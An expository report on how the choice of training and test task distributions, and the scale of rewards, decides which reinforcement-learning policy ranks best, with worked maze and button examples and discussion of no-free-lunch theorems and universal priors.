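# Task distributions in reinforcement learning: how the choice of training and test tasks decides which agent counts as good

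## Tasks, policies, returns and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to make sequences of decisions. An agent, here a program that chooses actions, tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) presents it alongside supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

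In much of the standard work on reinforcement learning, researchers train and test an agent in the same environment, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent for practical use has to cope with more variety. A household robot, for example, will have to work in kitchens it wasn't trained in. Researchers usually compare such agents by a single number, the average reward an agent collects over tasks drawn at random from a probability distribution. Their choice of distribution affects which agent scores best, and if the training tasks come from the same distribution, it also affects how the trained agent behaves.

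### A single task

A task is one fully specified environment together with its reward function. The standard formalism for a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$ (the number of steps available). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

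A T-shaped maze of six cells can serve as an example. The agent starts at the foot, one step below a junction. Arms of two cells each run left and right from the junction, and the exit is the far cell of the left arm. The states are the cells, and the actions are the four directions. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. Moves always succeed here, but on an icy floor one move in ten might send the agent sideways, and the transition probabilities would include that chance. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for entering the exit, which ends the run. The horizon is ten steps.

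A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness in it. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in the task, and its expected value in task $M$ is

$$V_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation averages over everything random in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. With $\gamma$ below 1, later rewards count for less. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game that pays 1 at the finish line and nothing before it, where only discounting gives the driver a reason to hurry. In the maze the cost per step does that job, so $\gamma$ can stay at 1.

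An agent that walks straight to the exit needs three steps and earns a return of 7. An agent that first walks to the end of the right arm, finds nothing and turns back needs seven steps and earns 3. With a horizon of six steps instead of ten, the second agent would end one cell short of the exit with a return of −6.

The 7 points are the oracle return, $V_M^* = \max_\pi V_M(\pi)$, which is the best return possible for an agent that knows in advance which task it faces. A policy's regret is how far its return falls below the oracle return, $V_M^* - V_M(\pi)$. The agent with the detour has a regret of 4. Regret is useful because the same return can be good in one task and poor in another. A return of 3 is poor in this maze but would be the best possible in one where the exit lay seven steps away. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with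 unknown odds. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines regret there as the difference, over a run of plays, between what the best machine would have paid and what the gambler's choices paid.

### Many tasks and one score

Now suppose the exit may lie at the end of either arm. This gives two MDPs with the same cells, moves and horizon but different reward functions. Beck and colleagues note that the tasks in a family commonly share their states and actions and differ in rewards, in transitions or in where the agent starts, although in principle a family can contain any tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz vary their racing game by making the track more or less slippery, which changes only the effect of each action.

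Let $p$ be a probability distribution over the family. The score of a policy under $p$ is

$$J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[V_M(\pi)\right].$$

For a finite family, this is the sum of the expected returns in each task, weighted by the task's probability. If the exit is on the left 80% of the time, an agent that tries the left arm first and turns back when it finds no exit scores $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 3 = 6.2$. The policy and the task determine $V_M(\pi)$, but whoever set up the test chose $p$, and almost everything later in this report depends on that choice.

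Kirk and colleagues define the same quantity in terms of a "context", which is the seed, identifier or list of parameters that picks out one task and stays fixed while the agent is in it. Their running example is Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI in which a program generates each level from a numerical seed. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range of levels. The training distribution is therefore uniform over 200 seeds and the test distribution is uniform over all seeds, and the same policy can have a different score under each.

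The line between a task and the randomness within it is partly a matter of convention. A simulator with an icy floor uses a random seed to determine when the agent slips, so one could treat each seed as a separate, fully predictable task. Kirk and colleagues instead keep such randomness inside the task, because nobody controls it in the real world. This choice affects regret. If each seed were its own task, an oracle that knew the task would foresee every slip and plan around it. The oracle's return would rise, and so would the regret of every ordinary policy, even though no policy had changed.

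Averaging regret over $p$ ranks policies in the same order as the score. Average regret equals the average oracle return minus $J_p(\pi)$, and the average oracle return does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest score also has the lowest average regret. The ranking can change if we compare policies on the worst task instead of the average. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) prefer regret against the best policy for the specific test task because it is robust in the worst case. For a similar reason, minimax regret aims to make the largest regret over all allowed tasks as small as possible.

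### What the agent knows about its task

The definitions so far don't specify what the agent knows about its task when it starts. Someone may tell it the task, for instance with the label "left" or "right". Beck and colleagues call it multi-task reinforcement learning when the agent has an accurate description of its task, and they regard this as generally the easier problem, since the agent doesn't have to find out which task it faces. An arbitrary number is not enough to describe a new task, because the agent can't infer anything from a number it never saw in training.

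In other cases the agent gets no label, but its first observation identifies the task. If the whole floor of the maze is red when the exit is on the left and blue when it is on the right, an agent that has learned the code knows its task before it moves. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that the state at the start of an episode fully determines the task. With either a label or a coloured floor, a single policy can in principle reach the oracle return in every task, because it can contain a separate rule for each.

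In the remaining case, the task is hidden. Both versions of the maze look alike from the starting cell, and the agent learns which one it is in only by walking to the end of an arm. Beck and colleagues describe a robot cook in a stranger's kitchen that has to find out which cupboard holds the pots. Their subject, meta-reinforcement learning, deals mainly with this case. It trains an agent on many tasks so that the agent adapts quickly within a new one.

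Real applications mix the three. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a self-driving car knows its destination, sees some of its circumstances directly and must infer others. The mixture can also change between training and use. A simulated robot could read the exact friction of the floor, but a real one would have no such reading, so a policy that relies on it may be useless outside the simulator.

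Extra knowledge about the task can never lower the best achievable score, because a policy can ignore it. But a trained agent may not benefit from it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which agents that observed the context directly did not always do better than agents that trained over the same kind of variation without seeing it.

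### Memory

A memoryless policy uses only the present observation, while a history-dependent policy uses everything the agent has seen so far in the task. In a single MDP whose state the agent can see, a memoryless policy is enough to reach the highest return. It is no longer enough when the task is hidden, as in the maze when the agent observes only the cell it stands in.

| Policy | Return, exit left | Return, exit right | Score, exit left 80% of the time |
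|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task and walks straight to the exit | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tries left, then remembers and turns back | 7 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Memoryless, always heads left | 7 | −10 | 3.6 |

The memoryless agent in the last row walks to the end of the left arm, finds nothing, steps back, and is now in the same cell from which it went left a moment ago. It goes left again, and keeps doing so until the ten steps run out. A memoryless policy could toss coins along the way and so wander out of the dead end eventually, but the same coins would delay it whenever the exit did lie on the left. (A step counter in the observation would rescue it in this particular maze, because the agent could then tell its first visit to a cell from its second.)

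A hidden task is a case of partial observability, in which the agent's observation leaves out part of the true state. Beck and colleagues treat the full state as a pair, the identity of the task and the state within it. The agent observes the state within the task, its own last action and the last reward, but not the task's identity. The observations must include the reward because the agent may need to work out the reward function. The best policy then depends on either the whole history or a sufficient summary of it, such as the belief, which is the probability of each possible task given what the agent has observed.

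Even with perfect memory, an agent that doesn't know the task usually gets a lower average return than one that does. In the table, the agent that turns back scores 6.2 against the oracle's 7, and no other policy without advance knowledge does better at these odds. This agrees with a bound in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), by which the best policy for an agent uncertain about its environment cannot beat, in expectation, the best policy for an agent that knows it. The two are equal when, for example, the agent's prior puts all its weight on the true environment. If the exit were always on the left, an agent that tried left first would match the oracle.

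Regret depends on how long the agent stays in the task and which part of its stay counts toward the score. Beck and colleagues allow for a trial of several episodes in the same task, the first few of which may not count. If the maze agent gets two runs with the exit in the same place, it averages 6.2 on the first and 7 on the second, for a total of 13.2 against an oracle return of 14. If the first run doesn't count, the agent's regret is zero and it no longer matters which arm it tries first. A claim that one agent scores higher than another must therefore specify the horizon and the scoring rule, as well as $p$.

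### Where the setting came from

Three lines of work arrived at this set-up from different starting points. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues survey, the designer expresses prior knowledge of an unknown environment as a probability distribution, and the agent updates it as evidence comes in. Their example is an online shop that does not yet know how customers respond to its suggestions. The "learning to learn" tradition treats the distribution as a source of practice tasks from which an agent learns to adapt. Mutti and Tamar trace this tradition to Schmidhuber in 1987 and, in its recent form, to Duan and colleagues in 2016, while Hoppmann and Scholz follow it up to the Adaptive Agent, a general-purpose system from DeepMind. Researchers turned to procedurally generated games such as Procgen out of a more practical concern that policies trained in one fixed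 environment often failed when only the random seed changed.

The question has become more pressing now that developers train language-model agents on large collections of synthetic environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 of them with 10,000 tasks. Training on only 10 environments made the agent much worse, probably through overfitting, while 100 and then 526 brought steady gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no training environments to 1,978 raised the average score over four tool-use tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after the first 500. But in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, which used a pool of 200 environments for agents that take in images, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that adding more types sometimes lowered performance. They held the total computing budget fixed, so each new type left less training for the others. That may explain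 part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because a subset of 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict, could outperform the full pool.

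## How the task distribution decides which policy ranks first

Take a family of only two tasks, A and B, and let $p$ be the probability of drawing A. The score of a policy is then

$$J_p(\pi) = p\,V_A(\pi) + (1-p)\,V_B(\pi).$$

The policy's expected returns in the two tasks don't depend on $p$, so its score follows a straight line from $V_B(\pi)$ to $V_A(\pi)$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Each policy has its own line, and the choice of distribution sets the value of $p$ at which the policies are compared.

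### Three policies and two crossings

Suppose specialist A returns 10 in task A and 0 in task B, specialist B does the reverse, and a generalist returns 6 in both. If task A is drawn with probability $p$ and task B otherwise, their expected returns are $10p$, $10(1-p)$ and 6.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Score at $p=0.7$ | Score at $p=0.5$ | Score at $p=0.3$ | Score at $p=0.5$, rewards in B tripled |
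|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 10 | 0 | **7** | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Specialist B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | **7** | **15** |
| Generalist | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 | 12 |

Specialist A's line crosses the generalist's where $10p = 6$, so specialist A ranks first when $p$ is above 0.6. By the same arithmetic, specialist B ranks first when $p$ is below 0.4. The generalist ranks first in between, although it isn't the best policy in either task.

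A generalist can fail to rank first even at intermediate values of $p$. One that returned 4.5 in both tasks would rank below a specialist at every value of $p$, because at least one specialist always averages 5 or more. An agent that tossed a fair coin at the start to choose which specialist to follow would also do better, averaging 5 in each task.

Near a crossing, the best score hardly changes but the winning behaviour changes a lot. Between $p = 0.59$ and $p = 0.61$, the best score rises from 6 to 6.1, while the winner's return in task B drops from 6 to 0. A reader who sees only the average score could miss this drop, which matters to anyone who has to use the agent in task B. The slope of a policy's line, $V_A(\pi) - V_B(\pi)$, measures how sensitive its score is to errors in the estimate of $p$. An error of 0.1 changes either specialist's score by one point and leaves the generalist's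 unchanged.

The best achievable score at each $p$ is $J^*(p) = \max_\pi J_p(\pi)$, the upper edge of all the lines. In the example it falls from 10 to 6, runs flat, and rises to 10 again. This edge is always convex, meaning that it never bulges upward between two points. To see why, let $q = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)p'$ be a blend of two distributions. For any policy,

$$J_q(\pi) = \lambda J_p(\pi) + (1-\lambda)J_{p'}(\pi) \le \lambda J^*(p) + (1-\lambda)J^*(p'),$$

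and since this holds for every policy, it holds for the best one. In practical terms, a developer who can build a separate agent for each of two groups of customers does at least as well on average as one who must serve both groups with a single agent.

With three tasks, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each policy's expected return is a flat plane above it. The same algebra applies with more tasks. If a policy is best under two distributions, it is also best under every weighted average of them, so the distributions that favour a given policy form a connected region. Under some distributions, many policies can have the same expected return, and the no-free-lunch theorem concerns the extreme case where all of them do.

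*Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models from the company Gnani.AI, both trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. The first was trained in four environments, and the second also practised following instructions in Indian languages, along with other changes. Their averages over 33 shared measures are almost the same, at 0.661188 and 0.661233. But the first model scores 61.3% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, against 48.2% for the second, while the second scores 72.3% on a Hindi test of instruction following, against 50.6% for the first. If the test consisted of only those two benchmarks, the first model would rank first when coding had more than about 62% of the weight, and the second would rank first when it had less. Each model comes from a single training run, so the near-tie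 in the averages could be luck. The gaps on individual benchmarks are far larger, and whether they balance out depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

### Reward scale as a hidden weight

The last column of the table changes only the rewards in B, which are all three times as large. The two tasks are still equally likely, and all three agents behave as before. Specialist B now wins with 15 points against 12 for the generalist, which had been ahead.

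Tripling the rewards in B has the same effect on the ranking as making B more common. If the rewards in task $i$ are multiplied by a positive number $c_i$, the score becomes $\sum_i p_i c_i V_i(\pi)$, which ranks policies as the original rewards would under the distribution

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i c_i}{\sum_j p_j c_j}.$$

If $p = 0.5$ and returns on task B are multiplied by 3, task A has an effective weight of 0.25, well inside the range where specialist B ranks first. The generalist now ranks first only if $p$ is between about 0.67 and 0.82. Adding a fixed bonus to every policy's return on B would raise all the scores equally, so the ranking would not change.

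Sampling tasks equally often does not necessarily give them equal weight in the average return. A game that counts points in thousands can outweigh one that counts them in tens, even though the choice of scale is arbitrary. Score normalisation puts returns on a common scale before averaging, but the choice of normalisation also determines how much each task counts.

The same effect occurs during training, because larger returns produce larger changes to the agent's parameters. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single neural network on 57 Atari games. The running average of returns rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. With the games' original rewards, IMPALA, a standard agent, reached a median score of 0.3%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, so on at least half of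 the games it did little or no better than random play. PopArt rescales each game's updates using a running mean and spread of that game's returns. With PopArt, the same kind of agent reached a median of 107.0%.

PopArt also gives the network a separate value estimate for each game, which could have helped on its own. Hessel and colleagues therefore tested an agent with the separate estimates but no rescaling, and it did slightly worse than the plain agent. The older remedy, clipping each reward to a small range, raised IMPALA to 59.7%, but it changes the task. If no reward is negative, a clipped agent learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size. Games with frequent rewards still produce larger returns after clipping, so some of the hidden weighting remains.

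Many developers of language models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reduces the effect of differences in reward scale between tasks. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels the effect of multiplying every reward by a constant, but it also inflates the training signal from prompts where nearly all answers did equally well or equally badly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason, so the differences in scale between tasks return.

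*GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the size of the learning signal varied across nine types of long-document task. It averaged the size within each type, then divided the spread of those averages by their mean. This ratio was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO, and 0.18 with one divisor for each type of task. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), the gradients for arithmetic were up to about 5.7 times as large as those for other tasks, as if arithmetic had a learning rate that many times as high.

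Correcting this can bring only a small gain for language models. Lv and colleagues' full method, which also gives hard prompts more weight, raised their average benchmark score only from 62.2 to 63.0. Their rewards all lie on scales of roughly 0 to 1, whereas returns in Atari games differ by orders of magnitude, which probably explains much of the contrast.

### When the distribution does not matter

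Sometimes one policy is best in every task. For example, two versions of a maze that differ only in the colour of the walls have the same best route. If a policy returned 10 in both A and B, its line would be flat along the top of the graph, and no other policy would beat it at any value of $p$.

The other case is an agent that knows its task, like the one in the maze with the coloured floor, and has room for a separate rule for each. Nothing it does in one task then costs it anything in another, so

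$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i V_i(\pi) = \sum_i p_i V_i^*,$$

where $V_i^*$ is the oracle return in task $i$. The same policy reaches this maximum for every $p$. Its score may still vary with $p$, because some tasks offer more reward than others, but its rank does not.

Every task that matters needs some weight, because what an agent does in a task with probability zero doesn't affect its score. The first of Gnani.AI's runs came close to this, since none of its four environments explicitly rewarded answering in the language of the question. On a reading comprehension test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 36.5 to 17.2. The model could tell the language from the prompt, and before the run it had mostly answered in that language. Raj and colleagues also found that, in samples from early in training,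 answers in Latin script earned more reward on average than Indian-script answers to the same prompt. So the training may have pushed the model towards English as well as failing to discourage it, though the answers differed in more than their script.

Real agents have limited capacity, data and training time, and each limit makes tasks compete. Hessel and colleagues describe a network's ability to represent what it has learned as one resource that tasks compete for. A small network that can store either one full solution or two rough ones faces a choice similar to the one among the three policies in the table, even if a label identifies the current task. More capacity should reduce this competition. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) cites a finding that multi-task networks improve significantly with more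 parameters.

An agent with enough capacity to master both tasks can still run out of training time. Suppose it needs 1,000 episodes to master A and 9,000 to master B, and training is limited to 10,000 episodes. An even split uses 4,000 episodes on A after the agent has mastered it and leaves B unfinished. Drawing B nine times out of ten lets the agent master both. The best training distribution can therefore differ from the test distribution, even when the test weights A and B equally.

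Corrado and colleagues argue that this kind of misallocation is an underrated cause of uneven results. Earlier work mostly blamed conflicts between the updates that different tasks call for. Their method gives the agent more practice on the tasks where it is furthest from a target return. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, this improved performance on the worst task, as intended, and also gave a higher overall return than existing ways of scheduling tasks. The higher overall return fits the arithmetic above, since practice on a mastered task adds little to the average.

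Reweighting the training tasks doesn't always help. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared a fixed, equal mixture of mathematics, logic and science prompts with three methods that adjust the proportions during training. Over 12 matched runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, the three methods changed the mixture but scored only 0.16 to 0.61 points above the baseline of 49.00, and the confidence intervals for these gains all included zero. Perhaps the three subjects draw on similar skills, in which case the trained policies would score about the same however the subjects were weighted. Because the baseline was an equal mixture, the experiment doesn't show whether adjusting the proportions would improve on a lopsided one.

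Lv and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed which tasks were in the pool. They trained a model on 8,000 examples drawn at random from each of three successive versions of their dataset. The average score was 52.8 with the first version and 55.0 with the second. For the third, they added examples aimed at weaknesses that the tests had revealed, including memory over long texts, and the average rose to 62.2. On one memory benchmark, the score rose from 40.7 to 67.5. Because the number of examples was fixed, the gain came from their content. The researchers removed training questions that shared long strings of words with test questions, but they had still shaped the training distribution around the benchmarks they then used to evaluate the model.

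### Where task distributions come from

In many projects, $p$ follows from other decisions or constraints, such as how a program builds levels or how much data of each kind was available, and nobody writes it out.

**Level generators.** With a generator such as Procgen's, the researcher chooses the number of training levels, and every other level has weight zero in training. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports separate training and test rewards for agents trained on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels of a Capture the Flag game. Drawing seeds evenly doesn't make different kinds of level equally common. If one seed in a hundred produces a maze with a locked door, locked doors have 1% of the weight, and the programmer who wrote the generator may not have chosen that weight deliberately.

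In **domain randomisation**, the designer picks ranges for a simulator's physical parameters, such as friction or mass, and trains the agent on new tasks sampled from them. Robotics researchers use it because they can't measure the real world exactly and want a policy that copes with the conditions it meets there. The ends of a range determine how much weight each value inside it gets. If a robot trains on floors whose grip is uniform between 0.2 and 1.0, a quarter of its floors have a grip below 0.4. Extending the upper end to 1.8 cuts that share to an eighth, even though the designer left the lower end at 0.2.

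Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, use a version of domain randomisation that departs from the fixed ranges. They describe each task with a list of numbers and draw a pool of candidates from the initial distribution. A second model predicts how badly the agent will do on each candidate, and the agent trains on those where it is predicted to do worst. This avoids running the agent on every candidate. With this method, the training distribution shifts whenever the agent improves, and the choice of tasks can lag behind because each update may change which tasks are hardest.

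The variation between tasks can also come from data. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) trained several neural networks to predict how an environment responds to actions, each on a different random part of the recorded experience. They treated each network as a task, with the same reward function and equal weight. The tasks differ only where the networks disagree, which is mostly where there is little data. This method avoids having to guess a range for friction, but the tasks don't account for errors that all the networks share.

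Researchers also write lists of named tasks by hand and average performance over them. Corrado and colleagues use MT10 and MT50, lists of 10 and 50 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. The 57 Atari games are another such list. The standard objective gives each of $k$ tasks a weight of $1/k$, so a kind of task counts for more if the list splits it into more entries. If a list has separate entries for opening and closing a drawer, drawers count twice.

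**Mixtures for language-model agents.** Developers combine environments for mathematics, coding, office work and so on, and some publish the proportions. Raj and colleagues give them for the second of their two runs:

| Environment | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6,192 | 40.5% |
| Instruction following in Indian languages | 3,179 | 20.8% |
| Structured outputs | 1,932 | 12.6% |
| Workplace assistant | 1,804 | 11.8% |
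| English examples | 1,509 | 9.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 684 | 4.5% |

These percentages are what remained after they filtered the prompts by difficulty and capped the number from each environment, not targets set in advance. They included English examples because, after earlier training on Indian languages alone, the model had begun to answer English prompts in Indian scripts.

The supply of data also strongly affected the task mixture that Lv and colleagues used. They sampled prompts uniformly from their dataset, so the weight of each task type equals its share of the data. Four of the nine types make up 92% of the dataset. Summarising long documents accounts for 0.5% (120 of 22,965 examples) because good source material was scarce. Few users of such a model would give summaries that weight.

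Whether a task mixture is even depends on whether one counts tasks or environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of cooperating language-model agents on 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks. Science and education account for 85% of the tasks but only 15% of the environments, while software accounts for 4% of the tasks and 33% of the environments. To keep environments with many tasks from dominating, they drew an environment first and then a task within it. An environment was more likely to be drawn when the agents' average reward in it had recently been changing, up or down, and less likely once progress leveled off. The run used 30,509 distinct tasks, a little over 1% of those available.

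Computing time also affects the task mixture. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a fixed ratio of subjects in each batch and moved from easier to harder prompts within each subject. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained on most environments together but put software engineering in a separate stage because those tasks were slow enough to delay the rest. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used so many environments that each contributed only a few samples to a batch. Its developers trained more than ten specialised models and then used them to teach a single one. This is an attempt to build one agent that matches the returns of both specialists in the earlier example.

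The mixture a developer specifies may still differ from the one the model learns from. GRPO compares answers within a group, so it learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers receive the same reward, and many developers discard such groups. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), which covers the two Gnani.AI runs, gives the consequence as a formula:

$$s_{\text{effective},e} \propto s_{\text{nominal},e}\; p_{\text{mixed},e}.$$

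An environment's share of the remaining groups is proportional to its specified share times the fraction of its groups with mixed results. If two environments each supply half the prompts, and 80% of the groups are mixed in one but only 20% in the other, the actual split is 80 to 20. Environments that the model always fails or always solves disappear from training. As the model improves, an environment's share can therefore rise and then fall while the specified mixture stays the same. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) warns that this bias towards tasks with fewer discarded prompts may even lower the average score. In the Gnani.AI runs, the remaining logs don't record which groups were discarded, so the developers can't reconstruct the distribution they trained on.

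## Whether any task distribution is neutral

Developers often can't say in advance which tasks an agent will meet, so they might want a default distribution that favours no policy. One of the three main candidates treats every task as equally likely, and another gives simpler tasks more weight. The third applies to tasks that differ only in their rewards, and draws the reward functions from a distribution based on as few assumptions as possible. None of them is usefully neutral, because each either favours some policies through an arbitrary choice in its definition or makes all policies tie.

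### Every task equally likely

The best-known result about the uniform distribution is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. It concerns search algorithms, not reinforcement learning. A search algorithm looks for a good point of an unknown function by evaluating one point at a time, and it can use the values it has found to choose the next point. Under the theorem's conditions, all search algorithms perform equally well on average. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) sets out, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many points and possible values, and that the average gives equal weight to every function from the points to the values. It also requires that an algorithm never evaluates the same point twice, and that its performance depends only on the values it finds.

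To see why, take three points, each with a value of 0 or 1. That gives eight equally likely functions. Suppose an algorithm evaluates one point and finds a 1. Four functions remain, and at either of the other points, two of the four have a 1, so the chance of finding another 1 is one half whichever point the algorithm evaluates next. The same reasoning applies at every later step, because the values already seen carry no information about the rest. If there are $n$ possible values, any particular sequence of $m$ results therefore has probability $1/n^m$ under every algorithm.

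*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that an algorithm that does especially well on one set of functions must do correspondingly badly on the others. For example, in a search for the lowest point, an algorithm that walks downhill loses to one that walks uphill on as many functions as it wins. The same trade-off holds when averaging over distributions instead of functions, so treating all distributions alike doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone who claims that an algorithm performs well has to argue for a particular distribution.

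A tie among all algorithms depends on a strong assumption about the world, even though it may look perfectly neutral. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a uniform distribution over functions puts nearly all its weight on functions that look random. Knowing such a function's value at one point doesn't help predict the value next to it, and few people believe this is true of the problems they want to solve.

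The tie also holds only under narrow conditions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms tie on a limited set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which value belongs to which point always gives another function in the set. A set of smooth hills is not, because a shuffled hill is no longer smooth. They report that only a negligible fraction of possible sets are closed under permutation, and that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to be. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the tie disappears except in a few extreme cases.

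### Two buttons and two presses

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent can repeat an action that worked. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and gets two presses. Each button gives a reward of either 0 or 1, with equal chance, and its reward stays the same for the whole task. The four possible tasks are equally likely, and together they favour neither left over right nor high rewards over low ones.

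| Policy (first press is left) | Both pay 0 | Only right pays | Only left pays | Both pay 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left again | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Press right next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Keep a winner, leave a loser | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **1.25** |
| Leave a winner, keep a loser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The agent that presses a button again if it paid and switches if it didn't earns the most on average, even though the tasks are uniformly distributed. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only agents that never repeat a button. Those agents can press left then right or right then left, and both orders earn the same on average. If an agent can return to a button, its first reward becomes useful because the button's payoff stays fixed. The distribution is uniform over payoffs but still assumes that payoffs persist.

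The tie returns if we drop that assumption and draw a separate random reward for every history, so that the reward for the second press can depend on the first press. There are two possible first presses and four possible pairs of presses, so a task consists of six separate rewards, each 0 or 1, and there are 64 equally likely tasks. Every policy now averages a total reward of exactly 1.0, because whatever the agent saw on its first press, either button gives a reward of 1 on the second with probability one half.

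Only 4 of these 64 tasks have buttons with fixed payoffs. The policy that keeps winners averages 1.25 on those four, so it must average 59/60 on the other 60, while the reverse policy averages 61/60 there. Tasks with fixed payoffs become a much smaller share as tasks get longer. With ten presses there are $2^{2046}$ tasks, and still only four have fixed payoffs. A task distribution can therefore be completely neutral between policies, but only if learning from experience gives no advantage on it.

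### Uniform in what?

If a designer gives up on neutrality between policies and spreads the weight evenly over the parameter that describes the tasks, the result depends on how the designer writes that parameter. Suppose a floor's friction lies between 0.01 and 1. One designer draws the friction uniformly, another its logarithm, and a third the stopping distance of a sliding object, which is inversely proportional to the friction.

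| Uniform over | Median friction | Share of floors with friction below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | about 0.5 | 9% |
| Logarithm of friction | 0.1 | 50% |
| Stopping distance | about 0.02 | 91% |

These differences are large enough to change which agent ranks first among the two specialists and the generalist from earlier. Suppose task A is any floor with friction above 0.1 and task B is any floor below it. If the designer draws friction uniformly, task A's share is 91% and specialist A ranks first. Drawing the logarithm of friction uniformly makes the share 50%, and the generalist ranks first. Drawing stopping distance uniformly makes it 9%, and specialist B ranks first.

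Symmetry sometimes settles which task distribution is neutral. If a maze's exit can be in the left or the right arm, and the two versions are mirror images, an even split is hard to argue with. A similar argument for friction seems much harder to find, since a slippery floor and a rough one aren't mirror images. A designer who knows something about real floors would do better to use that knowledge to choose the distribution.

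### Giving simpler tasks more weight

People who expect some order in the world may prefer a distribution that favours orderly tasks. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* argues that if a computer program generates the unknown function, one should put the uniform prior on programs instead of functions. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a particular 10-bit program has probability $2^{-10}$ and a particular 20-bit program has probability $2^{-20}$, so functions with short programs get most of the weight. According to the paper, this "universal distribution" concentrates on structured functions without favouring any particular class of them.

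Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter applied the same idea to agents in 2007. They wanted to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they needed weights for those environments. In their measure, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu(\pi),$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$ and $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Apart from the fact that the weights may add up to less than 1, this is the average score over a task distribution, with program length in charge of the probabilities.

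AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined some years before, is the policy with the highest possible score. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it as a theoretical standard for what a perfectly general agent would do.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so defining $K$ requires choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. A task that takes 20 bits to describe on one machine might take 100 on another. For some purposes the choice hardly matters, because a program for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it. Changing the machine therefore changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of the translator.

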